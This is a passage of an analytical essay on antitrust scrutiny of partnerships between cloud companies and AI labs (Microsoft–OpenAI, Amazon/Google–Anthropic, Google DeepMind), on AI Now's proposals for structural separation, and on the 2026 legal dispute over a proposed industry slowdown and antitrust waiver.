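The FTC's staff were concerned that the deals could keep compute and skilled engineers from other developers, make it harder for the labs to switch suppliers, and give the investors confidential information. These were mostly possibilities, but there was some direct evidence for the first. One cloud company complained internally that a few large customers with steep discounts were using a disproportionate share of its scarce chips. In 2023 one cloud company admitted that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups. The staff did not know whether this was still true.

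Lina Khan said in the FTC's announcement that the report showed how partnerships "can create lock-in". But the report does not find that anyone broke the law, and it describes analyzing the effect on competition as beyond its scope. Kak and Myers West had advised Khan, so the report isn't fully independent support for AI Now, though its facts come largely from the companies' own documents.

Two Republican FTC commissioners voted to publish the report but rejected its section on possible harms. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, which Melissa Holyoak joined, Ferguson (2025) argued that a quick study of three deals could not support broad conclusions. He wrote that readers should skip the section or read it "with tremendous skepticism". He objected mainly to the evidence, and he still wanted the FTC to make sure that Big Tech did not control AI innovators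 in order to blunt a competitive threat.

The British and European authorities considered the narrower question of whether the deals counted as mergers. British law recognises three levels of control, from lowest to highest: material influence over a company's policy, the practical ability to decide that policy, and a controlling interest. A deal can count as a merger if it moves the investor up a level. Microsoft conceded that it had had material influence over OpenAI since 2019. The concession had little consequence, because the time limit for reviewing that step had passed.

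After 15 months, the CMA decided that Microsoft had a high degree of influence over OpenAI's policy but did not determine it. The decision relied partly on changes made in January 2025, during the inquiry. Microsoft exchanged its exclusive right to supply new compute for a right of first refusal, and allowed OpenAI to build capacity elsewhere for research and training. The decision therefore describes the partnership as it stood in March 2025, and leaves open whether Microsoft had more control before. The CMA also wrote that the partnership could still raise competition concerns even though it did not count as a merger.

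By contrast, the CMA's *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) found no material influence. Other investors had similar consultation rights and might want different things, and Anthropic seemed to have arranged its supplies to avoid depending on one company. Contact between the two firms was mostly technical. In the Amazon case, the CMA had no power to act because Anthropic's British turnover was below £70 million and the two companies' combined share of supply was below 25%. It therefore never settled how much influence Amazon had.

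Merger law can apply to a deal even if no one buys shares. According to Linklaters' *The rise of ‘intelligent’ partnerships*, when Microsoft hired the core team of the start-up Inflection and gained access to its technology, the CMA treated the deal as a merger but cleared it because Inflection did little business in Britain.

European merger law requires a controlling influence, and ABC News' *European Union's competition boss signals fresh AI scrutiny for Microsoft-OpenAI deal* reported that the European Commission dropped its review after deciding that Microsoft did not have one over OpenAI. Officials were then asking Microsoft's rivals whether its exclusivity clauses with OpenAI harmed competition, Fortune (2024) reported. That was probably the better question, since a supplier can shut out rivals without controlling its customer.

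### Google DeepMind

None of these tests applies to Google DeepMind, because Google bought DeepMind in 2014, reportedly for more than $500 million. In 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that DeepMind's leaders had spent years seeking more legal independence and that Google had refused. Because Google wholly owns DeepMind, the laboratory cannot use new investors and suppliers to renegotiate, as OpenAI could with Microsoft.

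Google is vertically integrated, from the chips that train its Gemini models to the search, email and office software that include them. AI Now calls this an "unbeatable advantage" and points out that a US court found in 2024 that Google held an illegal monopoly in search. Google does have an advantage, because it can put a new model in front of people who never chose it, but ChatGPT's success shows that "unbeatable" is too strong. Google also avoids paying another company's profit margin on compute, which may make its products cheaper as well as making it harder for rivals to compete.

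### The case for the partnerships

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that takes money from technology companies, thinks such deals are good for competition. Training frontier models costs more than most start-ups can raise, so a cloud company's money and chips let a newcomer challenge established firms. On this view, regulators should wait for evidence of harm rather than treat an investor's size as evidence in itself.

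Regulators agree with much of this. In a speech on the European Commission's approach, reprinted by IEU Monitoring (2024), the speaker considered the deals good for competition in principle but warned that exclusivity could entrench market positions. But the alternative to a partnership might have been worse. Without Microsoft's money, OpenAI could have failed or sold itself outright, leaving Google DeepMind with fewer serious rivals.

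ITIF's argument is strongest on competition between labs, but a deal can add a competitor in AI models while protecting established cloud companies. The argument applies less well to a start-up that couldn't rent chips because a partner lab had them, or to a smaller cloud company that couldn't bid for OpenAI's business while Microsoft's contract was exclusive.

### Are the labs still dependent?

OpenAI has loosened its ties to Microsoft considerably. In October 2025 it completed the restructuring that AI Now had thought Microsoft could block. The deal left Microsoft with its 27% stake and rights to OpenAI's technology until 2032, but Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on compute. OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, and within a week it signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon. In April 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft revised their terms again, making Microsoft's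 licence non-exclusive, allowing OpenAI to sell its products through any cloud, and capping the revenue it shares with Microsoft.

An investor in full control would probably not have agreed to all of that. But OpenAI's bill for cloud services grew as its contract loosened, and one of its new suppliers was Amazon. OpenAI depends less on Microsoft than it did in 2023, but it still depends on the small group of companies that AI Now is worried about.

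Anthropic's figures are larger. *Fortune* reported that Anthropic's securities filing of 2 November 2026 disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reported that an amendment eight days later raised the total to $900.9 billion, with $70.7 billion due within 12 months of the end of September. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $17 billion, or $68 billion a year at that rate, so it needs to keep growing to cover its commitments.

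Sean (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that Anthropic has to pay Google a minimum of $121.3 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion, whether or not it uses the capacity. Together these make up about 31% of the commitments disclosed that day. They are too large for Anthropic to abandon, but spread widely enough that no single cloud company could easily dictate to it. Google has the largest share, although Google DeepMind competes directly with Anthropic. Google therefore earns money when its rival does well, as AI Now would predict, but it has also chosen to supply that rival on an enormous scale rather than shut it out.

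Anthropic now has less need of its investors' cash. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, noted from its October filing that its revenue had overtaken its compute costs. It is still vulnerable to compute prices, and blamed a third-quarter operating loss of $567 million mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. The cloud companies also face a risk, because they are building for a customer whose ability to pay depends on years of further growth. AI Now partly anticipated this in its 2025 chapter, which described the partnerships as moving from exclusivity to "mutual dependence". That description fits the evidence much better than the 2023 claim of ownership.

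So the two labs still depend on Big Tech for compute, but they are now very large companies with their own bargaining power. It is less clear whether they are dominant in the legal sense, since they compete closely with each other and with Google. But the CMA's reason for leaving Amazon's influence undecided surely no longer applies. A company with $17 billion in quarterly revenue would almost certainly pass Britain's turnover test, even though the threshold rose to £100 million in January 2025, so the next deal of this kind could force the CMA to rule on the question of influence.

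## What would AI Now's antitrust proposals change, and would they work?

AI Now's staff have asked for stricter review of takeovers and investments, rules on how powerful companies treat their customers, and structural separation, which forbids a company that controls one layer of an industry from owning businesses in another. Separation would change the most, but AI Now has said little about how it would work for particular companies.

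### What AI Now has asked for

In September 2023, Vipra and Myers West (2023), in *Computational Power and AI*, listed seven approaches that regulators could take to the companies that supply compute:

- separate cloud services from chip design;
- separate chips from the software that runs on them, or make competing products work together;
- separate the development of AI models from cloud infrastructure;
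- oblige compute providers to serve all customers on equal terms, as "common carriers" such as railways must;
- intervene early against mergers;
- act against anticompetitive conduct, such as bundling chips with software by default;
- apply the rules for online marketplaces to services such as Amazon's Bedrock, which sells access to other companies' models.

Each proposal gets about a paragraph, with no size thresholds, limits on shareholdings or timetable for sales. The proposals are options for regulators and would need much more detail to become a draft law.

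Three months later, in *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record* to the Senate's antitrust subcommittee, Myers West (2023) asked first for more money for the agencies that enforce existing law. She also wanted a federal privacy law limiting the data companies collect, and new laws on the power of dominant platforms. She called two bills instructive. The American Innovation and Choice Online Act would restrain the largest platforms from favouring their own products, and the AMERICA Act would separate parts of the online advertising business. She did not ask the senators to separate cloud companies from AI developers.

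A joint submission to the European Commission by the AI Now Institute and seven other organisations, which AI Now's *Policy Brief* page dates to March 2024, dealt mainly with merger law. The groups wanted the Commission to review minority investments that fall short of control, and to presume that any takeover by a dominant company was illegal unless the company could show it was harmless. On conduct, they asked the Commission to bring the big cloud services and general-purpose AI models under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's rulebook for the largest platforms.

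*A Roadmap for Action*, the last chapter of the AI Now Institute's report *Artificial Power*, urges campaigners to make AI a fight about the industry's power. Elsewhere in the report, Brennan and colleagues back the US government's attempt to make Google sell its Chrome browser and break up its advertising technology business. They describe these remedies as "all but inconceivable a few years ago".

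### How separation works

The AMERICA Act is the closest thing to a model that AI Now has endorsed. When a web page loads, one piece of software offers the advertising space for the publisher, another bids on advertisers' behalf, and an exchange runs the auction. Google has leading products at all three points, so it can act for both buyer and seller while running the auction. The bill would bar large advertising companies from owning more than one part of this system. When Senator Thom Tillis asked whether this might have unintended consequences, Myers West named none (*Questions from Senator Tillis for Sarah Myers West*, 2023).

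An older American law shows how such a rule can fail. Some railways owned coal mines, and could charge competing mines more or leave them short of wagons. In 1906 Congress barred railways from carrying most goods they had produced themselves. Lina Khan has used this precedent to argue for the separation of online platforms. In 1909, however, the Supreme Court decided that the 1906 law still let a railway carry coal from a separate company in which it owned shares. Later decisions narrowed this loophole but did not close it immediately.

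The same gap could matter a great deal in AI, because Microsoft and Amazon own minority stakes in their partner labs. A law that banned only control would still allow those stakes. To prohibit them, the law would have to ban shareholdings above some low threshold, and AI Now has not proposed a threshold.

### Who would have to sell what

Vipra and Myers West do not apply their rule to individual labs, so the table is an inference from it, on the assumption that the rule covers minority shareholdings and a cloud company's own model-building teams.

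| Lab | What cloud companies would have to sell | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Microsoft's stake, about 27% in October 2025, and Microsoft's own model developers | OpenAI's promise to buy $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft's licence to its technology until 2032 |
| Anthropic | Amazon's and Google's stakes, and Amazon's own model developers | At least $276 billion in cloud spending that Anthropic owes to Google, Amazon and Microsoft |
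| Google DeepMind | Either Google DeepMind itself or Google's cloud business | Google's search, email and office products, and any supply contract that replaced ownership |

A forced sale of Amazon's and Google's shares would affect Anthropic the least. Anthropic now trades publicly, so neither company would have to find one buyer for its whole stake, and the shares carried no votes. Amazon and Google would lose their share in Anthropic's growth and presumably their right to be consulted. But Anthropic depends on them mostly through its cloud contracts, which would survive. Even without shares, they could still deliver chips late, raise prices at renewal, and see how fast Anthropic is growing.

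Microsoft would lose more, including its main reason to care whether OpenAI in particular succeeds. If it also had to give up its own models, it would have no motive to favour them over OpenAI's on Azure. AI Now wants to remove that motive, and doing so would be a real change, but OpenAI would still need another company's data centres.

Google would face the hardest choice. If it sold Google DeepMind, the new company would probably keep renting Google's chips for years, because its software is written for them. It would depend on one supplier, roughly as OpenAI did in 2019. It would also lose automatic access to Google's data and have to negotiate for anything from YouTube or Gmail. Vipra and Myers West expected separation to prevent some use of consumer data for training.

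Google might well prefer to sell the cloud business. It could then keep its laboratory, the data centres it runs for itself, and the search engine and phones through which its models reach people. The sale would satisfy a rule against combining models with cloud services, but Google would keep its distribution, the advantage AI Now calls unbeatable. Addressing that advantage would require also separating models from consumer products.

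The proposal to separate cloud services from chip design looks weaker. Vipra and Myers West worry that a cloud company's own chips tie customers to its service. But they also describe Nvidia as dominant in chips. Google and Amazon are among the few companies with the money and guaranteed demand to challenge it, so forcing them to sell their chip businesses could strengthen Nvidia, at least until those businesses found enough customers of their own.

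### Merger review and equal access

Britain has already tried something like AI Now's European proposal on minority investments, and the CMA stopped none of the three partnerships. A threshold lower than control lets a regulator review more deals, but the regulator still has to act in time and find harm. ARTICLE 19's *Submission to European Commission on Microsoft-OpenAI 'partnership' merger inquiry* (2024) called for an investigation under the existing EU rules, but the Commission dropped its review. The proposed presumption against takeovers would be stronger because uncertainty would count against the buyer, but it would not affect Google's purchase of DeepMind, which was completed in 2014.

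Equal-access rules deal more directly with the contracts that separation leaves in place. They would stop a cloud company from giving its own laboratory or its favourite partner better terms than a competitor gets. *AI and Market Concentration*, from AI Now's ally the Open Markets Institute, goes further and proposes regulating cloud computing as a public utility.

A duty to treat developers equally does not determine who gets chips when they are scarce. If ten developers want the same 100,000 chips, a regulator could order a queue, an auction or a share for each, but an auction would favour the labs that are already rich. Long contracts make the problem worse, because much of the capacity a newcomer might ask for is already promised to someone else.

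A duty to serve everyone could also conflict with safety policy. A common carrier usually can't turn away a customer it thinks is reckless, so a law would have to define exceptions. Vipra and Myers West mention a proposal by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, to sell chips only to companies that could demonstrate safe and ethical use. They say such measures need careful calibration.

### The sale that the government dropped

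The US government came close to testing part of this. In the search monopoly case, the Justice Department proposed in November 2024 that Google sell Chrome and its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic. Anthropic objected that losing Google's investment would give OpenAI and Microsoft an advantage. In March 2025 the department dropped the forced sale of AI stakes, citing the risk of unintended consequences, and asked instead for advance notice of future AI investments.

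The episode is awkward for AI Now because Anthropic, the company that separation was supposed to free, opposed it. Anthropic had an interest in keeping a rich shareholder, so its objection doesn't show that the sale would have harmed competition. But enforcers have to rely on evidence from companies in the market, and companies that depend on an investor have a strong reason to defend it.

In September 2025 Judge Amit Mehta also refused to order the sale of Chrome, partly because AI chatbots had risen since the case began. He instead barred Google from making exclusive deals to distribute its search engine, browser or Gemini app, and ordered it to share some search data with competitors. *Decision in US vs. Google Gets it Wrong on Generative AI*, an article in the AI Now Institute's press list, argued that the court had "failed to accurately examine the broader AI market and the effects of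 consolidated power".

A case about search could not easily have addressed that criticism, because a judge can only order remedies that fit the violation. The government had proved that Google paid to be the default search engine, not that it had bought influence over AI labs. Separating cloud companies from labs in general would probably require a new law from Congress.

### Efficiency, capital and China

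Google's chip designers and model builders work for the same company and can plan around each other's needs. Separation would replace that with contracts, which cost money and leave gaps. Vipra and Myers West do not estimate this loss, but they argue that separation would make clear which company is responsible for a model's safety, security and data. That may be true of a partnership in which two companies share a product, but not of Google DeepMind, where one company is already responsible for everything. Splitting it could let the two resulting companies blame each other.

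The objection about capital was strong in 2023. Vipra and Myers West themselves cited an estimate by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz that AI companies had spent more than 80% of their capital on compute. They treat this as the reason start-ups end up in lopsided deals, but they do not say who else would have paid for the compute. They also doubt that public computing would provide an alternative soon, since the proposed American research cloud would probably have to rent from the same large companies.

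Anthropic's stock market listing weakens the objection in Anthropic's case, but the objection still applies to the next start-up, which will need billions before it has much to sell. Congress could perhaps let cloud companies invest early and require them to sell their stakes once a lab reached a certain size, though AI Now has not suggested this.

Brennan and colleagues answer the objection that separation would help China mainly by arguing that the industry uses talk of an arms race to win subsidies and avoid scrutiny. It surely does, but the objection could still be correct. A better reply is that integration does not seem to have put American labs ahead, since OpenAI and Anthropic reached the frontier without belonging to a cloud company. Separation would also leave the chips and data centres where they are. Any slowdown would come from years of litigation and reorganisation, and nobody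 has a good estimate of how large it would be.

### Would more competition mean a faster race?

People who worry about losing control of AI also object that if labs cut corners because they fear being overtaken, a policy that creates more rivals could make AI more dangerous.

AI Now came closest to replying in 2023, when Vipra and Myers West blamed "toxic competition" on the cloud companies, which were rushing out AI products to protect their position in the cloud market. They argued that separation would remove that incentive. Even without it, OpenAI and Anthropic would have their own reasons to hurry, including enormous compute bills, and would keep competing after Microsoft and Amazon had sold their shares.

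On the other hand, separation wouldn't necessarily add many rivals, because an independent Google DeepMind would still be one laboratory. Equal access to compute is more likely to bring in new laboratories, so it may do more to speed up a race, even though it sounds like the milder proposal. Some people who fear catastrophe support competition policy anyway. The Future of Life Institute's *Competition in Generative AI* (2024) warned that Big Tech's dominance could influence regulation and worsen systemic risks, a year after the institute called for a pause.

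The conflict became practical on 12 September 2026, when Amodei published an essay calling for a coordinated slowdown or pause among frontier labs in democratic countries (Kahn, 2026, *Push for AI regulation mounts*). Competition law generally forbids rivals to agree on how much they will produce or how fast. Amodei therefore wanted the US government to mediate, or at least to grant an antitrust waiver, which would let competitors coordinate in ways the law might otherwise forbid. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), he asked for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

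Altman and Elon Musk quickly agreed that the industry should slow down, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also responded favourably. Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that OpenAI had promised to match Anthropic's offer of employee-like access for independent evaluators. She added that the European Commission could not grant an antitrust waiver even if asked, because the EU abolished individual exemptions in 2004.

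Altman then said OpenAI would not wait for an exemption or legislation. The next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Three days later, on 18 September, four paying subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company SpaceXAI.

The subscribers argue that an agreement to improve products more slowly gives customers less for their money. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes a complaint that cites no leaked documents or secret witnesses and says the companies made their agreement "in public". The subscribers cite the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they needed one, and they do not allege that the companies' safety fears are fake. Their lead lawyer also warned that AI "could kill us all" if companies control safety through private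 agreements, which seems at odds with demanding that products improve faster.

The companies can argue that praising an idea in public is different from agreeing to carry it out. Lehane's statement makes that argument harder, although the joint work might have involved only tests and information. If the plaintiffs prove an agreement on pace, good intentions may not be a defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a professional society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding among engineers protected public safety.

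Lawyers still disagree about how far AI companies can legally cooperate. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether existing law could allow companies to agree to slow down for safety, or whether such an agreement needed special protection. Sharing a test for dangerous behaviour seems fairly safe legally. Agreeing on a release date is much riskier, but it is hard to imagine a slowdown without some agreement about timing.

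The Trump administration did not help the labs. It called their request for an exemption "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360 reported that AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators. It described the exemption they wanted as broad, whereas Amodei's essay had asked for a narrow one.

Some critics of monopoly were just as hostile. In the *Washington Monthly* article *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request for an exemption a ruse and proposed another way to structure safety talks. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares. A pause tends to favour whoever is ahead. But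 Altman refused to wait for a waiver, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that legal immunity was the real goal.

None of these critics speaks for AI Now, whose press list for that September includes no position on the waiver. The list does include Myers West telling Al Jazeera that nobody benefits from "an unregulated sector that's engaged in the race to the bottom". Her view of the problem is close to Amodei's. AI Now has long demanded enforceable law, which suggests its remedy would be a legal limit that binds every lab. Companies bound by the same law would not need a private agreement with each other. Such a law could coexist with a break-up, but it would need support from a government that, in autumn 2026, opposed both the waiver and the slowdown.
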